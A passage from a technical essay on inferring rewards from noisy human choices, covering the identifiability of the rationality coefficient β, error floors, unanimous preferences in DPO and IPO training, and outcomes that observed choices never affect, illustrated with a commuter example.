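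The alternative is to measure something besides preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer from a language model an unknown mean reward and an unknown spread. Preferences alone can't fix the scale of these quantities, because multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the noise in advance. The anchor method instead adds the probabilities that an answer's reward exceeds each of two thresholds, and the gap between the thresholds sets the unit of reward. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent of the time, a normal distribution for its reward must have a mean of 1 and a spread of about 1.

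Choices don't determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves β(r(A) − r(B)) unchanged. A commuter who takes the bus on 17 of 20 trips could prefer the bus and usually choose what she prefers, or prefer the train and usually choose the opposite of what she prefers. Both explanations fit her choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every *planner*, their term for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, has a reversed counterpart that behaves identically when given the reversed reward. Watching the commuter in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed planner and reward can match her behaviour there too.

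Simplicity does not rule out the perverse commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original on that measure, since it needs little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, combined with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People infer one another's preferences and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

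One of these assumptions is that β is positive, which is easy to accept. Suppose a learner instead gave β = 1 and β = −1 equal prior probabilities, and treated each reward and its reverse alike. The posterior would stay evenly split between each reward and its reverse, so the mixture would be zero everywhere, and even a thousand observed bus rides would give no basis for choosing a pass. A little doubt about the sign matters much less. With 99 per cent of the prior on the positive sign, the mixture keeps its ranking and 98 per cent of its size. Doubt about the size of β is harder to deal with, because no particular value is as easy to justify as a positive sign.

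### Why a wrong β spares a single reward

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong β still arrives at a reward function that ranks every policy correctly, where a policy is a rule for acting in each state. If the commuter's reward is $r$ and her true β is 2, a learner who assumes β = 1 recovers $2r$, which ranks policies exactly as $r$ does.

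The true β may even depend on the reward. A commuter who cares about comfort might choose carefully, with β = 2, while one who cares about speed might choose hastily, with β = 1/3. A learner who assumes β = 1 would recover twice the true reward for the first commuter and a third of it for the second, which are both positive multiples of the true reward.

An error in β is the only departure from the Boltzmann model that always preserves the whole ranking of policies. If the learner needs only the best policy, it can tolerate any behaviour in which the best action in each state is also the most frequent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1. Even a slight error about the person's discount rate, or about how actions lead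 to outcomes, rules out any guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. These are worst-case results, so a small error does not necessarily do this much harm to every reward.

Small errors in the observed choice probabilities can also produce large errors on this measure. A very small reward and its reverse both predict nearly random choice, so a slight error can lead the learner to infer one instead of the other. Because the distance ignores scale, it treats this mistake as the largest possible error. The mistake would matter less to a learner who averages over hypotheses, since a reward that small hardly changes the average, but how much this helps depends on how well the learner estimates the scale.

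Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a continuous choice rule that ignores the scale of rewards must predict the same behaviour for every reward, so choices would reveal nothing. If a rule ignores scale, shrinking a reward steadily towards zero never changes the predicted behaviour. If the rule is also continuous, it must predict that same behaviour for a reward of zero. This holds whatever the starting reward, so every reward leads to the same prediction. Errorless choice ignores scale and can still distinguish between rewards, but only because it is discontinuous, with the slightest advantage turning an even split into certainty. Any continuous model of choice that can distinguish between rewards must therefore make behaviour depend on the reward's size for at least some rewards, and the learner has to assume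 something about how.

### Why the theorem does not protect a mixture

The guarantee covers a learner that has unlimited data, has settled on one reward function, and will use it in the environment where it was learned. It doesn't cover a learner that still has a mixture of reward functions. Multiplying a single reward by any positive number leaves its ranking unchanged, but to preserve the ranking under an average of several rewards, each must be multiplied by the same number.

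If the learner assumes β = 1 for both the careful comfort-lover and the hasty speed-lover, it puts comfort into the average at twice its proper size and speed at a third of its proper size, so comfort counts six times too much relative to speed. The average may then favour the wrong monthly pass, as it could when only the speed hypothesis was multiplied by ten. The proofs of Skalse and Abate allow each reward function its own scaling constant, but scaling the reward functions in a mixture by different constants can change which option the mixture favours.

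Unlimited data would usually solve the problem by ruling out every shape but one. The problem remains when data are scarce, or when the available choices don't distinguish between two hypotheses, no matter how many are observed.

### When every hypothesis shares the same wrong β

Suppose instead that the learner has β wrong by the same factor under every hypothesis. Let hypothesis $i$ have posterior weight $p_i$, fitted product $m_i$ and shape $u_i$. Its fitted scale is $m_i/\beta$, so the mixture is

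$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{m_i}{\beta}\,u_i \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\,m_i\,u_i.$$

Assuming the wrong coefficient β rescales every reward by the same factor. A learner who assumes β = 1 when the truth is 0.1 infers rewards that are ten times too small, but chooses the same action as it would with the correct β. This holds if there are enough data to determine the weights and products, and if the decision compares rewards only with other rewards.

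A fixed penalty for asking questions breaks the second condition. In the example of the ten mornings, comfort had a weight of 0.85 and a fitted product of 1.39, and speed had 0.15 and 0.41. Suppose the learner must now choose between a comfortable route and a quick one for the commuter, and can ask her first. If it doesn't ask, it picks the comfortable route, which at β = 1 loses 0.41 if speed is what she values. The expected loss is 0.15 × 0.41, or about 0.06, so a truthful answer is worth 0.06. If the penalty for a question is 0.1, the learner should not ask. At β = 0.1 the same answer is worth 0.61, so the learner should ask, even though it prefers the same route in both cases. If the learner had inferred the penalty from the commuter's own choices, using the same β, the penalty would also have grown tenfold and the error would have cancelled.

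The scale of a learned reward often matters when developers train a language model against it, because they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model they started with. With a standard form of the penalty, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / penalty weight). If two answers were equally likely at the start, their rewards differ by 1 and the penalty weight is 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If the developers had assumed a β one third as large, the learned difference would have been 3 and the figure 95 per cent. A developer who adjusts the penalty weight until the results look right corrects for a wrong β, perhaps without knowing it was wrong.

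A quantity in fixed units can also help measure the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model that subtracts a fixed margin from each reward difference and then divides by an unknown scale. For three answers A, B and C, adding the score for A against B to the score for B against C and subtracting the score for A against C cancels the rewards. This leaves a known combination of margins divided by the scale, which determines the scale unless the margins also cancel. The method needs margins in raw reward units and one scale for all comparisons, so somebody still has to supply the unit.

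A shared error also matters if the learner has firm prior beliefs about magnitude. Suppose its prior fixes the scale of both hypotheses at 1, so it cannot adjust the scale to fit the data. The comfort hypothesis agrees with two more of the ten mornings' choices than the speed hypothesis does, which makes it $e^{2\beta}$ times as probable. That factor is 7.4 at β = 1 but only 1.2 at β = 0.1. Now consider an action that gains 1 under the comfort hypothesis and loses 5 under the speed hypothesis. The learner should take it only if comfort is more than five times as probable, which requires β to be above 0.80. If the prior only favours certain scales, enough data will override it, though ten mornings may not be enough.

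### A break-even test for unequal noise

In the remaining case, β differs between hypotheses. The learner again fits each scale freely, so changing β under the speed hypothesis changes that hypothesis's fitted scale but not its fitted product or likelihood. If β is $k$ times smaller under speed than under comfort, speed's fitted scale is $k$ times larger than it would be with a shared β.

Apply this to the same action, which gains 1 shape unit under comfort and loses 5 under speed. With β = 1 under comfort, the expected change in reward is

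$$0.849 \times 1.386 \times 1 \;-\; 0.151 \times 0.405\,k \times 5 \;=\; 1.18 - 0.306\,k.$$

| β under comfort ÷ β under speed | Expected change in reward | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.87 | take the action |
| 2 | +0.56 | take the action |
| 3.84 | 0 | indifferent |
| 5 | −0.35 | decline |
| 10 | −1.89 | decline |

With a shared β, the action looks clearly worthwhile. If β under speed is more than about 3.8 times smaller, the learner should decline it. All five rows assign the same probability to the ten choices, so those choices cannot be used to determine which row is right.

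For any two hypotheses and any action that gains $g$ shape units under the first and loses $l$ under the second, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} = \frac{p_1\,m_1\,g}{p_2\,m_2\,l}.$$

A learner can compute this ratio before acting and consider whether such a difference is believable. If the ratio is 1,000, the decision is fairly safe, but if it is 1.2, the decision depends almost entirely on the assumption that β is shared. The commuter's 3.8 falls between these. At that ratio, she would follow a preference worth one unit of reward 73 per cent of the time if she valued comfort, but only 56 per cent of the time if she valued speed. That gap is large but not absurd, since someone who cares about speed may well be in a hurry and misread the timetable.

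The ordinary calculation therefore assumes that *the person's noise, in reward units, is the same whichever hypothesis is true*. In the Boltzmann rule, 1/β measures that noise. By using one β throughout, the learner treats a unit of noise under the comfort hypothesis as equal to a unit of noise under the speed hypothesis, and converts rewards between the hypotheses at that rate. Each hypothesis describes a different person the commuter might be, but she is only one of them, so no number of her choices can show how noisy she would have been if she had valued something else.

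The break-even point also depends on the prior over scales. The 3.8 comes from giving each hypothesis its best-fitting scale. If the learner instead treats all scales up to 100 as equally likely and averages over them, a smaller β under speed increases speed's influence in two ways. Speed's typical scale grows by the factor $k$, and the range of scales that fit well widens by the same factor, which raises speed's posterior odds by $k$. Speed's influence then grows with $k^2$, and the break-even ratio falls to about 2. The flat prior therefore roughly halves the margin for error here, although it may look neutral about magnitude.

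If β can vary between choices as well as between hypotheses, the choices constrain the reward even less. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) supposes that people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. If people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, β times the reward difference must be 1.39. A reward difference of 1 fits if β is 1.39 for that pair, and a difference of 100 fits if β is 0.0139. With a separate β for each pair, any reward that ranks the more popular option higher in every pair can match the data exactly. If people may also have a default, a lean towards one option regardless of its reward, then any reward at all can match. The paper proves that the likelihood is the same for all these explanations, so neither a larger model nor more of the same data can distinguish them. A prior can favour one, but then the learner's conclusion about the reward comes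 from the prior.

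## When the penalty on high stakes disappears

A single contrary choice limits the contribution of large scales only if three conditions hold. The probability of such a choice must keep shrinking as the stakes grow, the data must contain at least one, and its options must differ in whatever the hypothesis values so highly. If any condition fails, a hypothesis with enormous stakes can keep enough probability after the data to dominate the mixture.

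### Errors that never become rare

When Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards to people's comparisons of video clips, they modified the Bradley–Terry formula to assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds over a comparison and could answer with the arrow keys, so they may sometimes have pressed the wrong key when the better clip was obvious. The paper doesn't explain the 10 per cent figure, and none of its six ablation experiments, which remove or replace parts of the method, tests the adjustment.

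A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to an *error floor* of 5 per cent, a constant chance of error that does not shrink as the stakes grow. For the commuter, the chance of a contrary choice becomes

$$0.05 + 0.9\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta c)\bigr).$$

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives some of its simulated teachers a similar floor by flipping their answers with a fixed probability. A 10 per cent chance of a flip sets the floor at 10 per cent, twice the floor set by a 10 per cent chance of a random answer.

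The floor on error probability keeps occasional slips from distorting the fit. Under the plain logistic curve, one wrong keypress at a scaled difference of 10 has a probability of 0.000045, and the learner may shrink all its rewards to make that keypress more probable. With the floor, the probability is 0.05, so there is little reason to shrink the rewards. The floor also limits how much each wrong choice counts against a hypothesis with huge stakes.

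The table compares four noise models at β = 1. The power-law curve, $1/(2+2x)$ for a scaled difference of $x$, is illustrative. For the commuter's three train rides in 20 mornings, the last column shows the larger scale's contribution to the mixture divided by the smaller scale's, with equal prior probabilities on scales of 1 and 100.

| Noise model | Chance of error at a difference of 1 | At 3 | At 10 | At 100 | Contribution of scale 100 ÷ scale 1 |
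|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 28% | 3.9% | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-752}$ | below $10^{-2000}$ |
| Logistic | 27% | 4.7% | 0.0045% | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | $5 \times 10^{-125}$ |
| Power law | 25% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Logistic with 5% floor | 29% | 9.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 74 |

At a scale of 100, each bus ride has a probability of 0.95 and each train ride 0.05, so the record has a likelihood of $0.95^{17} \times 0.05^3$, or $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$. At a scale of 1, the two probabilities are 0.708 and 0.292, and the likelihood is $7.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The record is only about a quarter less likely at the larger scale, but that scale is a hundred times bigger, so it contributes about 74 times as much. Beyond a scale of about 10, the likelihood hardly changes, so contributions grow in proportion to the scale. A scale of a million would contribute about 744,000 times as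 much as a scale of 1.

A lower floor raises the scale at which the problem appears but doesn't remove it. With a floor of 1 per cent, scales of 1 and 100 contribute about equally after the 20 mornings. With a floor of one in a million, a scale would have to reach about $10^{14}$ to contribute as much as a scale of 1.

More data help if the person's error rate is above the floor. With the 5 per cent floor and 15 per cent of choices contrary, the best-fitting scale is 2.1. After about 55 choices, a scale of 100 contributes no more than a scale of 2.1. For a scale of a million, this takes about 186 choices. If only 5 per cent of the choices are contrary, the floor accounts for all of them and the best-fitting scale is infinite. For example, one train ride in 20 mornings gives a fitted product of 2.9 under the plain logistic curve and an infinite one with the floor.

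Between the logistic curve and the floor lie error rates that fall slowly. Suppose the chance of a contrary choice falls as $c^{-a}$ when the scale $c$ is large. The agreeing choices then have probabilities close to 1, so a record with $k$ contrary choices has a likelihood proportional to $c^{-ka}$. Multiplying by the size of the scale gives its contribution at equal prior probability:

$$c \times c^{-ka} = c^{\,1-ka}.$$

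A scale's contribution is its size multiplied by the likelihood of the observed choices. If the probability of an error falls as the scale to the power $-a$, then after $k$ contrary choices this contribution shrinks as the scale grows only if $ka$ is greater than 1. If $a = 0.3$, raising the stakes a thousandfold makes an error about eight times rarer. Three contrary choices then cut the likelihood by a factor of about 500, so the larger scale still contributes twice as much as the smaller one. A fourth raises that factor to about 4,000, and the larger scale contributes only a quarter as much. An error floor corresponds to $a = 0$, so no number of contrary choices is enough. Under the logistic curve, one contrary choice is enough, because errors become rare faster than any power of the scale.

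A prior that already disfavours large scales makes the requirement easier to meet. Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem on Cauchy priors to other noise curves. For a single reward hypothesis with at least one contrary choice, their sufficient condition for a finite posterior mean comes down to

$$\int_0^\infty c\;p(c)\;e(c)\,dc < \infty,$$

where $p(c)$ is the prior density and $e(c)$ the chance of a contrary choice. Because a Cauchy density falls as $1/c^2$, any power law with $a$ above zero satisfies this. An error floor does not, and the posterior mean is then infinite.

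A practitioner can look for a floor by plotting the observed error rate against the predicted difference in reward. If the curve levels off above zero, the penalty on high stakes has a limit. But few records contain enough choices with a large predicted difference to show this. Even 300 such choices without an error are compatible with a floor of 1 per cent, and experiments are needed to measure how often people err when a great deal is at stake. It is easier to widen the prior and refit the model. Under the plain logistic model with a flat prior on scales up to 100, the posterior mean scale for the commuter is 1.88, and it stays at 1.88 when the prior extends to 1,000. With the 5 per cent floor, the same extension moves the mean from 47 to 497.

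### Choices that all agree

If the commuter takes the bus on all 20 mornings, no finite scale fits best, just as for the diner who always chose soup. This holds for any noise model in which errors become rarer as the stakes grow. A program that maximizes the likelihood by gradient ascent therefore keeps raising the scale. Under the logistic curve, the slope is about $20\,e^{-\beta c}$ once $\beta c$ is large, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to $\beta c$. The final scale depends mainly on when the programmer stopped training.

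*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a general version for rewards with many weights. If some set of weights ranks every observed choice correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions converge to those of the *maximum-margin* solution. For weight vectors of a given length, this solution makes the smallest reward difference among the observed choices as large as possible.

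Suppose the commuter always picks the more comfortable of two routes when they differ only by one unit of comfort, and always the quicker when they differ only by two units of speed. The smallest reward difference is largest when both kinds of choice have the same difference, so comfort ends up with twice the weight of speed. The result is the same whether she faced the first kind of choice once or a hundred times. This outcome is specific to gradient descent, and the paper warns that an adaptive method such as Adam can arrive at different weights. The noise model matters too. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that convergence to the maximum-margin solution holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. So when choices are unanimous, a technical decision about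 training can affect the shape of the inferred reward as well as its scale.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of such training as mostly an increase in the length of the weights while their direction changes slowly. A practitioner would see the loss keep falling slowly towards zero and the rewards keep growing, even though the model already ranks every training choice correctly. With a single reward hypothesis, this does little harm and can even be useful. For example, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* fits the noisy model to simulated preferences that contain no errors, which relies on larger rewards making the model nearly deterministic.

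A Bayesian learner has a prior to hold the scale down, but then the prior decides the answer. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for the reward of each state. If the learner knows nothing, they propose a uniform distribution between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, or a flat one without bounds. Where most states probably have negligible reward, they prefer a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution. For tasks with a few valuable goal states, they use a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of a bounded range. The table applies three of these families to the commuter's scale after 20 bus rides, keeping only positive values and setting β = 1. (The positive half of a Laplace distribution is an exponential one.)

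| Prior on the scale | Posterior mean | Most probable scale |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to 100 | 52 | 100 |
| Uniform up to 1,000 | 502 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian, spread 10 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Gaussian, spread 100 | 82 | 9.9 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 13.4 | 5.3 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | 103.5 | 7.6 |

The table has no row for the unbounded flat prior because the resulting posterior probabilities don't add up to a finite number. Under the other priors, the posterior mean increases almost one for one with the width of the prior.

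Under the Gaussian and exponential priors, making the prior ten times wider raises the most probable scale by only a few units. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior. Someone used to those algorithms may therefore conclude that the prior on magnitude hardly matters. But the mixture uses the posterior mean, which depends heavily on that prior.

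Researchers do not always choose the bound for its realism. Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling method converges quickly if $R_{max}$ shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. They consider this harmless because the learner can multiply the average reward by a constant afterwards. But by then the bound has already affected the likelihood. With 1,000 states, a bound of 0.001, a discount factor of 0.95 and a rationality coefficient of 1, the long-run values of two actions can differ by at most 0.04. Under every hypothesis, the expert then picks the better of two actions at most 51 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average reward afterwards restores its size but does not recover the evidence lost from the expert's choices. Raising the coefficient to compensate would violate the condition that makes sampling fast.

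A prior on behaviour may be easier to defend than a prior on magnitude, because people often have some idea of how careful someone is but rarely of how many units of reward a bus ride is worth. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) introduce a prior on how close to optimal the person's policy is, which they consider more natural to specify. For the commuter, this might be a belief that she takes the option she values less between 1 and 20 per cent of the time, which keeps the product between 1.4 and 4.6.

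One remedy is to drop any predictor that separates the choices perfectly, but Ghosh and colleagues note that this often removes the predictors most strongly related to the outcome. In reward inference, it would mean discarding a reward hypothesis because it fits the choices perfectly.

Engineers who train neural networks usually deal with the problem through regularisation and standardisation. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They then standardised the predicted rewards, to a standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, and called the scale arbitrary. The program that acts on the rewards therefore never receives rewards with an infinite scale. But a reward fitted to perfectly consistent answers ends up the same size as one fitted to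 erratic answers, so any information the errors gave about magnitude is lost.

### Unanimous preferences in language-model training

When each pair of answers from a language model is compared only once, every pair is unanimous. The consequences are most serious for methods that have no separate reward model to regularise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best known of these, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preferences. DPO still has an implicit reward, equal to the penalty weight τ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy.

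Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse DPO and ordinary reward-model training as cases of one objective. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Psi\bigl(P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\bigr)\bigr] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy being trained, $y'$ from the policy that generated the comparison data, and the last term penalises departures from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, the best policy is the same as for both established methods.

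Near certainty, small changes in probability change the log-odds a lot. Raising the chance that people prefer an answer from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent. If everyone prefers one answer, the reward difference is infinite, and the best policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero however large τ is. Small samples can produce the same result by chance. If people prefer an answer 80 per cent of the time, there is about a 50 per cent chance that three independent comparisons will all favour it, in which case the training method will treat it as a certain winner.

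To fix this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets Ψ to the identity so that the policy maximises the probability of preference itself. Suppose everyone prefers the first of two answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. DPO learns to always give the first answer. IPO gives it with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 99 per cent at τ = 0.1, 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 51 per cent at τ = 10, so the penalty again keeps the policy closer to the reference as τ rises.

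They also trained both methods for 18,000 steps on a small problem with three answers, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C once each. DPO converged on always giving A at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These experiments demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how much damage it does in a large language model, which the paper leaves to later work. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary reward-model training may suffer less. Regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting unanimous preferences fully, so its rewards stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

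Later papers have largely accepted this diagnosis. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts IPO because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO enforces its constraint only at the optimum, not during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says practitioners can recognize the problem when training loss approaches zero while evaluation results get worse.

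The remedy, IPO, has had a more mixed reception because it controls the stakes by capping them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward for an answer as the probability that people prefer it to an answer from the reference policy, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which pushes too hard on pairs where the true difference is small and too little where it is large. The reward also depends on which answers are compared. An answer that beats a weak rival 90 per cent of the time and a strong one 60 per cent of the time gets a higher reward if the data contain more weak rivals. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how IPO's optimal policy depends on the sampling of comparisons and on the reference policy. IPO therefore avoids infinite rewards, but its unit of reward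 comes from the design of the data set.

Other researchers change the data or the treatment of uncertainty. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) has an AI evaluator compare the same answers several times and averages the results, so the recorded preference can fall between 0 and 1. It uses human comparisons to correct the evaluator's bias. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a pessimistic ensemble, which consistently improved on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

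### Outcomes that no choice affected

A reward hypothesis may also value something that was never at issue in the observed choices. Write it as

$$r(x) = c\,u(x) + M\,v(x),$$

where $v$ is the extra outcome and $M$ is its value. If $v$ is the same for every option on a menu, the extra term adds the same amount to every reward. It therefore cancels out of the Boltzmann rule, and the likelihood does not depend on $M$. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models with many parameters: comparisons identify only those directions in the parameters that change reward differences.

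Let $v$ be 1 if an old bridge outside the commuter's town stays standing and 0 if it collapses. Neither the bus nor the train goes near the bridge, so hypotheses that value it at nothing, at a thousand and at a billion all give her 20 mornings the same probability. Suppose the learner's prior for the bridge's value $M$ is independent of her tastes in transport, and gives one chance in a million to $M = 10^9$ and the rest to $M = 0$. The average value of the bridge is then 1,000, and the 20 mornings don't change it. The fitted product for comfort is only 1.73. At β = 1, a plan that raises the bridge's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 10, more than any ride to work. Standardising the rewards would not help if the learner measures their spread over the options it has seen, because the bridge adds nothing to that spread.

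Inverse reward design deals with a version of this problem, in which a designer writes a reward function for one environment and a robot then works in another. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). In an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the training terrain was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test terrain also had 5 per cent lava. Lava had never affected the robot's behaviour in training, so rewards that penalised it were as likely as the one the designer had written. The robot avoided the lava by planning cautiously over the whole range of possible rewards. If it had maximised the average of those rewards instead, and its prior had treated lava as equally likely to be good or bad, the two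 possibilities would have cancelled out and it might have driven straight across.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each state with a baseline. The baseline cancels any constant added to a hypothesis, which could otherwise make that hypothesis the worst case without changing the choices it predicts. Cautious planning still relies on the prior to limit how bad lava could be. Without that limit, a worst-case planner will accept any other loss to avoid the slightest chance of touching lava.

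Sometimes the observed choices do affect the extra outcome, but only slightly. Suppose the bus crosses the old bridge and each trip raises the chance of collapse by one in a million. Under a hypothesis with $M = 10^9$, one trip then lowers expected reward by $10^9 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1,000 units. With β = 1 and a comfort value of 1.73, the probability of a bus ride is below $10^{-433}$, so a single ride practically eliminates the hypothesis. This only works if the learner keeps the comfort value at an ordinary size. A hypothesis with comfort at 1,001.73 and the bridge at a billion predicts the 17 bus rides and three train rides as well as a comfort value of 1.73 does when trips pose no risk to the bridge. Only choices on mornings when the bus takes another road would distinguish the two.

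The argument also depends on the commuter having known about the bridge. If she didn't know that the bus was wearing it out, then as far as she knew both options left it equally safe, and $M$ cancels as before. Suppose the learner is 99 per cent sure that she knew. Her first bus ride then makes the billion-unit hypothesis only about 100 times less likely, because the 1 per cent chance that she didn't know is enough to explain the ride. Further rides barely lower its probability, because if she didn't know on the first morning, she probably didn't know on the others. A prior probability of one in a million falls to about one in a hundred million, and the bridge still adds 10 to the average reward. The possibility of ignorance works like an error floor that applies once to the whole record instead of to each choice. The learner would learn more by telling her about the bridge and watching what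 she does next than by watching any number of further mornings without telling her.

The same gap can occur in language-model training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers in which people compare only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, but infinitely many policies minimise it, each giving the third answer a different probability. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO and IPO, need data covering everything the policy might produce. Methods that generate new answers during training need coverage only of what the best policy would produce.

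A practitioner can detect this case by comparing the posterior for $M$ with its prior. If they are identical, the choices carried no information about that outcome, however many there were, and $M = 0$ fits them exactly as well as $M = 10^9$. Unanimous choices are different because small scales fit them badly, so they at least shift the posterior towards larger scales.

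## Estimating the rationality coefficient

Most of the commuter's numbers so far used β = 1 only because the formula needed a value. Anyone who cares about the size of the inferred rewards has to justify that value, which can't be done from the choices alone because they determine only the product of β and the rewards. Every method of estimating β therefore needs another input, such as a convention, a task with known payoffs, a prior or response times, and that input also sets the unit of reward.

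### Leaving β at 1

The easiest approach is to set the coefficient to 1, as Kaufmann and colleagues note the standard preference model does. The person's noise then sets the unit of reward, so when two options differ by one unit, she chooses the one with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time. A just noticeable difference, at which she chooses it 75 per cent of the time, is ln 3, or about 1.10 units.

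Some researchers pick another value by hand. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons and sets a separate coefficient in advance to represent how noisy the demonstrations are. Using 1 for both would mean assuming that people steer a robot as reliably as they pick the better of two paths.

The effect of lowering β depends on whether the learner fixes the reward difference between two options or infers it. If the learner fixes the difference at 1, a single choice multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that agrees with it over the reversed hypothesis by $e^{\beta}$, so a lower β makes each choice weaker evidence. If the learner instead fits the difference to the frequency of choice, a lower β implies a larger difference, as it did for the 20 mornings.

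| β | Odds from one choice, with the difference held at 1 | Reward difference implied by 80 per cent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 13.9 |

Both effects occur when training a neural network on labelled comparisons. At the start, when the predicted reward difference is zero, halving β halves the gradient of each label's loss with respect to the rewards. But if the data contain repeated labels for the same pair and training runs long enough, the difference ends up twice as large.

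### Calibrating on known rewards

A practitioner can also measure β by giving people a task with known rewards. This leaves β as the only unknown in the Boltzmann rule, and the practitioner picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, where an agent moves one tile at a time. Each gridworld had 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner, and a reward function gave each colour a value. The learner had 1,000 candidate reward functions. It first estimated β from five answers for each of four known reward functions. It then received five answers about an unknown reward function, updated its probabilities and acted on the posterior mean, which is the mixture. The researchers ran the test separately for demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, and emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot.

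When the simulated people were very noisy, the calibrated learner lost much less reward than one that assumed β = 1. It did about as well as a learner that knew the true β, and its estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average.

Because these simulated people erred exactly as the Boltzmann rule assumes, Ghosal and colleagues then added biases. Some people were short-sighted, some attended mostly to the most intense moment of a path, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When the learner used demonstrations, calibrating β helped with the first two biases but not the third. With the first two combined, the default learner lost 37 per cent of the achievable gain over random behaviour, the calibrated learner lost 11 per cent, and a learner that knew the exact biases lost 5 per cent. Calibration failed when every candidate reward function explained the biased behaviour about equally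 well, because no value of β could then single out the right one.

The estimate of β also affects which type of feedback a learner should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which the person picks from every possible path, are the most informative type only when β is high. A noisy person who demonstrates will often produce one of the many paths that reveal little, whereas the learner can choose a comparison that will be informative whichever option the person picks.

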